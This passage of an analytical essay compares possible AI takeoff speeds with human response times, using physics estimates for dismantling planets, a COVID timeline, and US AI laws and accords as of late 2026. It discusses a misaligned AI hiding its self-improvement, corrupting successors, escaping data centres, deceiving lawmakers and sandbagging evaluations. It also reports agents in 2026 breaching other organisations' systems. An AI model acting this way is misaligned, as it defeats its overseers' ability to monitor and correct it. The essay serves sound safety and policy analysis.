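To take a planet apart for good, somebody has to lift every piece of it away from all the others. The energy this takes is the planet's gravitational binding energy. For a ball of uniform density, it is

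E = 3GM² ÷ 5R,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. For the Earth,

E = 3 × (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × (5.97 × 10²⁴)² ÷ (5 × 6.37 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.24 × 10³² joules.

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. Dividing the energy by this power gives 590,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. The table shows the same calculation for other planets, along with the time it would take using only the sunlight that falls on each planet.

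| Planet | Binding energy (joules) | Time with the Sun's whole output | Time with the sunlight falling on the planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 79 minutes | 330,000 years |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10³² | 6.8 days | 41 million years |
| Saturn | 2.2 × 10³⁵ | 19 years | 45 billion years |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10³⁶ | 170 years | 85 billion years |

These times are minimums because they assume that no energy is wasted. Real planets are also denser in the middle, which makes them harder to pull apart. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) repeats an estimate by the physicist Freeman Dyson that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging the pieces would use 800 years of the Sun's output. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) estimates that ejecting all of Jupiter from the solar system would take less than 1,000 years.

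Three days of the Sun's entire output would be enough energy to destroy Mercury and Mars, but less than half of what it would take to destroy the Earth. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's remark is off by a factor of tens of thousands for Jupiter, at least for an AI that runs on sunlight. His argument about economic growth doesn't depend on the remark, since everyone could die even if the planets remained intact.

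An AI might use nuclear fusion instead. One commenter on the essay *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* points out that every planet from the Earth outward has fuel for it. The easiest fuel to use on Earth is the deuterium in the oceans, but fusing all of it would release about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, only 7% of the Earth's binding energy. Another commenter suggested that a projectile driven by roughly a Starship's worth of fusion fuel could take the Earth apart. If that means 5,000 tonnes, the fuel would release about 1.7 × 10²¹ joules, which is about a hundred billion times too little, though an impact of that size could still kill a great many people.

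### Building the collectors first

The last column of the table shows why an attacker can't just drop self-replicating machines on a planet and wait. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* considers the day side of Mercury, where sunlight is strongest and each square metre receives about 9,000 watts. Breaking rock into its elements takes about 10 megajoules per kilogram. Even with perfect efficiency and the Sun always overhead, the machines would break down about 9.5 metres of rock a year. At that rate, they would take more than 250,000 years to reach the planet's centre, 2,440 km down.

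To go faster, the attacker needs a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. (*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) notes that a solid shell would be mechanically impossible and unstable.) The best-known plan for building one comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, who wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies. They would make the swarm out of Mercury. Their machines launch material from the planet, turn it into collectors and beam the collected energy back to launch more. They assume that

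- the work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- a third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors arrives at the machinery as usable power;
- a tenth of that power goes into launching material, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost;
- half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.92 kg per square metre;
- turning launched material into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years.

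They calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

A rough calculation shows why the loop is so powerful:

1. One square kilometre at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives 9 billion watts, of which 3 billion reach the machinery and 300 million go into launching.
2. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 megajoules, so this launches 33 kg a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years.
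3. Half of that mass makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors.

Six multiplications by 670 turn one square kilometre into more than the 4.2 × 10¹⁶ that a full swarm needs. (This is only approximate, because material launched late in one round contributes little to the next.)

The five years are closer to what Ord calls a generation time than to a doubling time. Going from one square kilometre to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings. At five years each, they would take about 275 years, but the average doubling in the plan takes less than seven months.

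An AI with better factories might process the material in much less than five years. If processing took a month and nothing else changed, the whole job would take a little under two years. If processing were instant, the job would still take about three and a half months, because each collector has to run for 2.7 days to supply the energy for making another.

Leitl (1999), in *SPACE*, quoted an even faster estimate from Robert Bradbury, another contributor to the Extropians list, who claimed that dismantling Mercury and harvesting the Sun's entire output would take about 11 days. With all that power, dismantling Saturn would take about 60 years, Jupiter 600, and everything else about 12. When Leitl asked how Mercury could be dismantled so quickly, Bradbury (1999), in *SPACE*, replied that it would require machines that multiplied as fast as nanotechnology might allow. He added that the speed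 would also be limited by how thin the collectors could be and how long it would take to move them to the far side of the Sun. Mercury takes 88 days to orbit the Sun, so collectors on ordinary orbits could hardly spread all the way around it in 11.

Armstrong and Sandberg say Bradbury's unpublished analysis inspired their plan. The difference between 11 days and 31 years comes mostly from assumptions about machines that nobody has built. Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits and what people might plausibly build one day. They expect self-replicating machines and AI some time in the next few millennia, and the 31 years start only once the machines work.

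*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes a less ambitious project that is closer to present technology. Collectors built on Mars would supply the Earth with power, using a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The project would still take about fifty years, including four to deliver and set up the first equipment. Its timeline included a first large spacecraft landing on Mars in 2024, which didn't happen.

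### Seventy-eight doublings and a great deal of heat

The doubling formula from the previous section gives another way to time the destruction of Mercury. Starting from a one-kilogram machine, the number of doublings is

log₂(3.3 × 10²³) ≈ 78.

Seventy-eight doublings take 78 years at one a year, six and a half years at one a month, and just over three days at one an hour. Freitas's minimal machine, which might copy itself in 100 seconds, would need a little over two hours. So if such machines are possible, the number of doublings would not prevent them from finishing in a few days.

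Energy is a bigger obstacle. With hourly doublings, the machines would have to lift the last half of Mercury in a single hour. This would take about 40% of the Sun's output even if they wasted no energy, and any waste would heat the planet.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, calculates that Mercury's surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin (K) if all the Sun's power arrived there and turned into heat. That is some 17 times the temperature of the Sun's surface. Launching equipment has to stay solid, and the most heat-resistant material the post mentions melts at around 4,000 K. Mercury can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates depends on its temperature.

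The table assumes that half of the power lifts material and the other half becomes heat.

| Surface temperature | What happens there | Shortest time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Rock stays solid | 13,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Iron and rock melt | 840 years |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The toughest known materials melt | 50 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the power goes into lifting. If the other nine-tenths all became heat, every time in the table would be nine times as long. Their estimate of 31 years therefore looks too short unless the machines are far more efficient or can get rid of the heat in some other way. The Earth would take longer because each square metre of its surface has much more material beneath it. Dismantling it at 4,000 K, with half of the power wasted, would take nearly a thousand years.

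People have suggested several ways round this. Bradbury imagined growing towers out of the planet to hold up huge radiators. The blog post considers throwing rock a few hundred metres up for passing satellites to catch, so that the satellites would take most of the heat. An attacker who wanted only destruction could let the planet boil away, since at 97,000 K the average iron atom moves faster than Mercury's escape velocity, but that would take a nearly finished swarm. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* concludes that building a swarm would take at least several centuries and more likely many millennia. It also argues that one design of machine could hardly copy itself everywhere, because the rocky planets are mostly iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, while the icy moons offer hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. A commenter replied that tiny machines would only have to start the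 process and could then build larger tools suited to each place.

The heat problem is much smaller for an AI that wants the Sun's energy but doesn't care whether Mercury survives. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that most of each collector could be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Enough iron film to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg, not counting supports, which is a thousandth of Mercury's mass and about a seventh of the asteroid belt's. So the AI might build a swarm in years instead of centuries, without dismantling a planet. A complete swarm would also block the Earth's sunlight and end farming there, unless the AI left a gap.

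### What distance would buy a settlement

If people had a self-sufficient settlement elsewhere in the solar system, the extra time it gave them would depend on whether the attack came by spacecraft or as a signal.

| Destination | Radio signal from Earth | Spacecraft like today's | At 1% of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | About 3 days | 2 minutes |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 9 months | 5 to 37 hours |
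| Neptune | About 4 hours | 12 years (Voyager 2) | About 17 days |

Good opportunities to launch towards Mars come only every 26 months, so an attacker with today's rockets might need between six months and almost three years to get there, including the wait. A missile could travel much faster because it doesn't need to slow down on arrival. Even at perfect efficiency, accelerating a one-tonne missile to 1% of the speed of light would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules, the output of a large power station over seven weeks. The missile would hit with about the energy of a one-megatonne bomb. Nobody has built a launcher remotely like this, but a vastly superhuman AI might have one long before it had a Dyson swarm.

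The attacker could also launch the missiles early, in secret, and time its attack on the Earth for the day they arrived. The journey would then overlap with T₂ and give the settlement no extra time.

A signal would be faster still. People on Mars would depend on machines for air, water and power, and those machines would probably receive software updates from Earth. An attacker that had broken into the update system could send a fatal command in minutes. If the settlement had powerful enough computers, the AI could also send a copy of itself. A two-terabyte file takes about two days to transmit at 100 megabits a second. Even at a base near Neptune, the copy would arrive after only the transfer time plus the four hours a signal takes to get there.

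Cutting the connection would help if the settlers did it before the attack. They would have to refuse software, designs and perhaps even advice from Earth for years while nothing seemed wrong. A young settlement that still needed spare parts and expertise could hardly do this.

A disconnected settlement could use the time it gained to catch up with the attacker only if its industry grew faster than the attacker's. If its industry were a millionth the size, it would be 20 doublings behind, and if both sides doubled every year, it would still be 20 doublings behind when the attacker arrived three years later. The settlers might be safer if the attacker didn't know or care about them, but the attacker would have a reason to care, because survivors could one day build a rival AI.

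Backups are easier to hide than people, since a storage device can sit cold and silent inside an asteroid. Getting them there is harder, because a single two-petabyte brain scan would take five years to send at 100 megabits a second, so people would have to ship the backups on spacecraft. A well-hidden backup might outlast the attacker by centuries, but someone friendly would still need to run it, unless the storage device could build a computer and run the backup itself.

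For now, T₃ is practically zero, because the only people off Earth are on two space stations, which would run out of supplies if an attacker killed everyone on Earth. An independent and disconnected settlement on Mars could raise T₃ to between a day and three years, depending on the attacker's spacecraft. Dismantling the planets would probably take decades for Mercury and centuries or more for the Earth and Jupiter, but the inequality shouldn't include that time, because nobody would be left to respond.

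## Comparing the takeoff with the time people and safeguards need

The last of the four durations, T₄, is the time people need to respond. It has four parts:

- **Noticing:** somebody sees a sign of danger.
- **Agreeing:** enough of the people who matter accept what the sign means.
- **Deciding:** somebody with the authority to act chooses a response.
- **Acting:** people carry out the response until it takes effect.

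Suppose a company's engineers can switch off a data centre in an hour, but its managers take ten days to agree that something is wrong and two more to give the order. The response takes twelve days and an hour, and a faster switch would shorten it by an hour at most.

T₄ can also grow while people hesitate. Switching off a data centre works only while the AI is still inside it. If a copy gets out on day four, the managers miss their deadline by eight days and then need a countermeasure that can reach a copy in an unknown place. People might have only days in which switching off the data centre would work, even if an AI couldn't defeat them physically for years.

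### From eleven months to a few minutes

In the first year of COVID-19, some parts of the response went much faster than others.

| Date | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Health officials in Wuhan report cases of unexplained pneumonia | 0 |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 |
| 23 January 2020 | Wuhan goes into lockdown | 23 |
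| 30 January 2020 | The World Health Organization declares an international emergency | 30 |
| 16 March 2020 | A volunteer receives the first dose of a vaccine in a trial | 76 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises a vaccine | 337 |

Patients had been falling ill since early December 2019, so noticing the outbreak took about three weeks. The American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days after the virus's genome was published, and testing, manufacturing and approval took up nearly all the rest of the year. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Regulators could have avoided some of this delay by allowing trials that deliberately infected volunteers. After authorisation, it took until about November 2021 for half of the world's people to get a first dose.

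The lockdown came much sooner because it needed no new invention and no factories, only somebody with the power to order it.

Laws usually take longer than emergency orders. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to report on catastrophic risks, was proposed on 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. It took effect on 1 January 2026, 359 days after it was proposed. That count excludes the time spent on SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

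New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed a final amendment in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than eighteen months after the vote. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, over three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021.

Treaties can be quicker than this if governments have already done the groundwork. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a treaty banning most nuclear tests in less than two weeks, and it was in force by October. But the three governments had been holding formal talks on the subject since 1958.

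The fastest large-scale response people have built is for a nuclear attack. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take ten to fifteen minutes. Satellites detect the launch almost immediately, a president may have ten minutes or less to choose a response, and crews can fire within minutes of the order. Governments spent years building the satellites, radars and command posts and writing the plans, so that nobody has to invent or negotiate anything during an attack.

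Such a system can also react quickly to a mistake. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill hundreds of millions of people, whereas a mistaken pause in AI research wastes time and money. If an automatic alarm wrongly stopped a company's research for two days ten times a year, the company would lose about 5% of its research time. That would hurt the company in a close race, but the loss is small enough that AI companies could use far more sensitive alarms than a nuclear force can.

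### The argument that nobody would have time

The case for despair goes roughly like this:

1. A hard takeoff gives no clear warning before it begins.
2. People start to respond only after it has begun.
3. They respond at human speed.
4. The AI's rise, together with its conquest of the Earth, takes less time than such a response.
5. The AI therefore wins before any countermeasure works.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. For an AI that rose and took power within days, the historical examples leave little doubt about the fourth premise. The other premises are less certain, and people could make some of them false by acting early.

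### Would there be a warning?

A takeoff would probably follow a period in which weaker AIs did more and more of the research. People can see this stage, which METR and others are already measuring, so in that sense they have already had a warning.

It isn't a clear warning, though. Chan and colleagues admit in a note that it is tricky to define exactly when an intelligence explosion has begun. If everybody can see a rising curve but experts disagree about what it means, most of the delay comes from reaching agreement.

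Outsiders may also not notice that AI progress is speeding up. Chan and colleagues think a company could automate much of its research without outsiders knowing. They found that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies should measure.

Warnings inside a company may also be ignored. In 2026, AI agents at several companies acted outside their tests and got into other organisations' systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began doing this.

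An AI might hide the signs. Chan and colleagues note that recent systems have become harder to oversee. As people do less of the research themselves, they also lose the chance to spot problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system might then secretly corrupt the training of its successors. But fast self-improvement needs a lot of computing power, which somebody is paying for and probably monitoring. The AI would have to disguise what the chips were doing, or make its results look ordinary, until it no longer mattered whether people knew.

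So a takeoff without any signs seems unlikely unless it is extremely fast, but one whose signs are secret, disputed or ignored is much easier to imagine.

### Preparing before the alarm

People learned to deal with fires, epidemics and wars largely by trial and error. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this approach can't work for risks to the whole species because nobody would be left to learn from the error, so the response has to begin before the disaster.

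A safeguard prepared in advance can work even when an attack spreads too fast for people to respond. In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months earlier, and machines that had installed it were protected however fast the worm spread. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines that didn't have the fix.

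The equivalent for AI might be keeping research systems on isolated networks, or making training stop automatically when monitoring fails. Officials could also draft an emergency order and check that it is legal before they need it. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare such measures now and activate them as evidence comes in, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up.

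Slammer exploited a flaw that somebody already understood, but nobody has a list of the flaws a vastly superhuman AI would find, and engineers can't test a safeguard against a mind that doesn't exist yet. Safeguards prepared in advance are therefore more promising early in a takeoff, when they only have to stop a roughly human-level system from improving itself unsupervised. If that fails, the same safeguards would have to contain something much more capable.

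### Responding at machine speed

Defenders would have AI too. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence in cybersecurity could both move at the speed of AI and so keep pace with each other. They add that human organisations may still slow the defenders down. An AI might find a flaw and write the repair within minutes, but a hospital could take a month to approve and install it, while an attacker can act without anyone's approval.

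The attacker has an even greater advantage in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. Bostrom saw the same imbalance in nanotechnology. He thought a destructive self-replicating machine would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a period of vulnerability before the defence was ready. He had no measurements to support this, since neither the machine nor the defence exists.

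Better AI could help with the parts of T₄ that consist of thinking and talking. It might sort through evidence faster, and Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI helped groups of people find common ground. They also suggest using AI in government to help officials work faster. More speculatively, AI might speed up the development of brain implants that let people think and coordinate much faster.

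But the defenders' AI has to be trustworthy. If it is a copy of the attacker or a closely related system, it might share the attacker's goals, and Chan and colleagues describe reliably using AI to oversee other AI as an unsolved problem. The defenders' AI also has to be strong enough, and in a takeoff of a few days, it would be about a week old and far less capable than the attacker.

Overall, the premise that people respond at human speed is partly wrong for software and mostly right for anything that people have to manufacture.

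### Switching off the data centres

A leading AI needs a large number of specialised chips, which need electricity. Cutting the power, unlike making a vaccine, requires no research or manufacturing, so an early shutdown is probably the best answer to the claim that nobody would have time to respond.

Somebody has to know which data centre to switch off and have the authority to do it. Officials would be reluctant to cut power to a data centre that also runs services hospitals and banks depend on. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest working out procedures with the operators in advance, including ways to pause particular AI research jobs. Officials could order such a pause on weaker evidence, because a mistake would do less damage.

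A shutdown also has to happen wherever the dangerous system is running. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems might run outside their operators' computers and form lasting networks that are hard to contain. The need for specialised chips would limit where a large model could go, but a system that had stolen money or found human allies could rent them. If one country shut down its research, others might carry on. Each government would want proof that its rivals had stopped too, and engineers would have to build the tools for checking this before the emergency.

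### Three speeds of takeoff

The table compares the time needed for six responses with a takeoff that lasts ten days, one that follows the 17-month calculation, and one that lasts thirty years. The times for laws, orders and treaties are based on the historical examples, while the other response times are rough guesses.

| Response | Time needed | Ten days | 17 months | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
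| A company shuts down its own AI | Minutes to days | Only with monitoring and rules already in place | Yes | Yes |
| A government issues an emergency order | Days to weeks | Only if the order is ready and legal | Yes | Yes |
| A legislature passes a new law | One to three years | No | Only if it starts within months | Yes |
| Governments agree on a treaty | Months, after years of talks | No | Only if talks are well advanced | Yes |
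| People build a refuge | Months for a stocked shelter, decades for an independent settlement | No | A shelter at most | Yes |
| Everyone uploads | Decades, unless factories multiply very quickly | No | No | Perhaps |

In the ten-day case, people could use only what they had built beforehand. Even the deadlines for reporting a serious incident would be too long. New York will give developers 72 hours, almost a third of the time available, and California gives them 15 days.

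The AI might still need years to build factories and weapons after its ten-day rise, in which case T₂ would leave enough time for laws and perhaps treaties. But a vastly superhuman opponent would be trying to influence or deceive lawmakers while they negotiated, and they might not even know about it.

The 17-month calculation covers about 523 days, and SB 53 took 359 days, so a similar law would have to be introduced in the first five and a half months to take effect before the end. By then, progress would be only about 40% faster than at the beginning. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied by much more than that, so lawmakers would have to act on a change that experts could barely detect. A law that took as long as the RAISE Act to go from the vote to taking effect would be too late even if legislators voted on the first day.

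Most of the improvement also comes late. Software quality rises about sixteenfold between months 14 and 17, so a regulator who received quarterly reports could miss nearly all of it. In the faster version, full automation speeds up research at once and the whole process takes three and a half months. That would leave time for company shutdowns and emergency orders, but not for a new law.

In a thirty-year takeoff, people would have time for nearly everything in the table, but they might not use it. If AI gradually took over power grids, hospitals and armies, switching it off would become more disruptive every year, and people might wait until the disruption was unbearable.

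The longer timescales leave time to prepare refuges, though these may not work. A stocked shelter could keep people alive through a disaster that ended on its own. But an AI trying to kill everyone could search for survivors for as long as it took.

### What was in place in December 2026

The newest American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent board members oversee all of it. The controls should also keep models from accessing other people's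 systems in unintended ways.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord had no deadlines when it was signed. The companies and the White House agreed on deadlines 65 days later, on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies promised to form their safety teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

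The promise about the board review is weaker. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside the company had checked whether its controls worked.

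The White House has also set up a task force, which will have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), published in early October. That is quick for a government report, but longer than the fast version of the 17-month calculation.

State laws are stricter because companies have to obey them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, and send the state a confidential summary of those internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

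Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But the theft of a model, or a developer's loss of control over one, counts under the law only if it causes death or injury. A model that quietly copied itself to another data centre might therefore not count, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe. A sudden acceleration of research would not count at all, though the company might mention it in its quarterly summary.

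The law also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. This could shorten the time a company can hide a takeoff, if its employees understand what they are seeing.

New York's law is similar, but its 72 hours begin as soon as a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first fine would be 0.2% of that revenue.

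New York is still hiring the people who will read the reports. Its new oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, and the governor said that the state could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). By then the oversight office had opened its register of large developers, who must sign up by 1 January.

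These laws mainly give officials information, which could help them notice a danger sooner. They do much less to speed up deciding and acting, since neither sets out a procedure for halting a dangerous training run. A draft Senate bill would go further and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But it would also override state AI laws, so officials could lose some of the reports they would need to decide when to block a model.

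In a very fast takeoff, AI companies' own rules might matter most, because a company can stop its systems before a government has heard of the problem. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors carried on. A lone pause might hand the lead to a less careful rival. But without a commitment made in advance, managers would have to decide during the emergency whether to stop, under commercial pressure and possibly within hours.

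### Three priorities and who should have the power

Chan and colleagues say governments should prioritize seeing what is happening inside AI companies, developing ways to steer and restrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects.

Governments could require companies to report a standard set of measurements. These might include the share of research contributions that come from AI, how fast software is becoming more efficient, and how companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI researchers. The budget figures would help outsiders estimate r, the returns to research effort. Companies could also report how they decide to give AI more responsibility internally, and what has gone wrong.

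Reports may be late or misleading, so Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent inspectors inside some companies. The United States already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. An inspector might notice an acceleration within days, if the company gave them real access and they understood the work.

To restrain an intelligence explosion, governments could make further development conditional on good monitoring, or limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period. Such a limit would slow the takeoff to match the response, whereas most other measures are meant to speed up the response. But officials would need a reliable way to measure ability, and companies would have an incentive to make their AIs score badly.

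Chan and colleagues also recommend agreements between countries, with ways to verify them, and war games in which officials practise responding to an intelligence explosion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that a campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. In the 17-month case, such an agreement would help only if governments had negotiated much of it beforehand.

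Preparing society includes writing emergency plans for a loss of control, mass unemployment and conflict between countries. It also includes paying for better medical defences, which take a long time to build and would also be useful in an ordinary epidemic.

Many of these proposals would give governments new powers that they could abuse. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed rule that lets officials slow down every company except one they favour. A government could also use advanced AI against its own citizens. Seizing power normally takes the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and AI could replace some of them. Chan and colleagues would therefore give courts, legislatures and citizens AI tools, and require the government's AI systems to follow the law.

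Even if nobody abuses the powers, slower AI progress could delay new medicines, and detailed rules may soon be out of date because AI changes so quickly. For that reason, the think tank AEI argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point. California, New York and Illinois have begun this way. But transparency alone doesn't stop anything, and in a fast takeoff lawmakers would have no time to read the reports and write the next law.

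Using force or threats to stop another country's research would be even more dangerous. Chan and colleagues want governments to say in advance whether and how they would try to deter an uncontrolled intelligence explosion abroad. They also warn that a country may attack first if it expects a rival to gain a decisive military lead.

Making an emergency response faster can mean putting fewer checks on the person who orders it. The American nuclear system is fast partly because the president alone can order a launch. An AI emergency order could work the same way, but then one person would control the most valuable technology in the world, at least for a while. Legislators could limit the danger by making every order expire after, say, three days unless a court extended it. The judges would then have three days to understand evidence that experts at the companies might still dispute.
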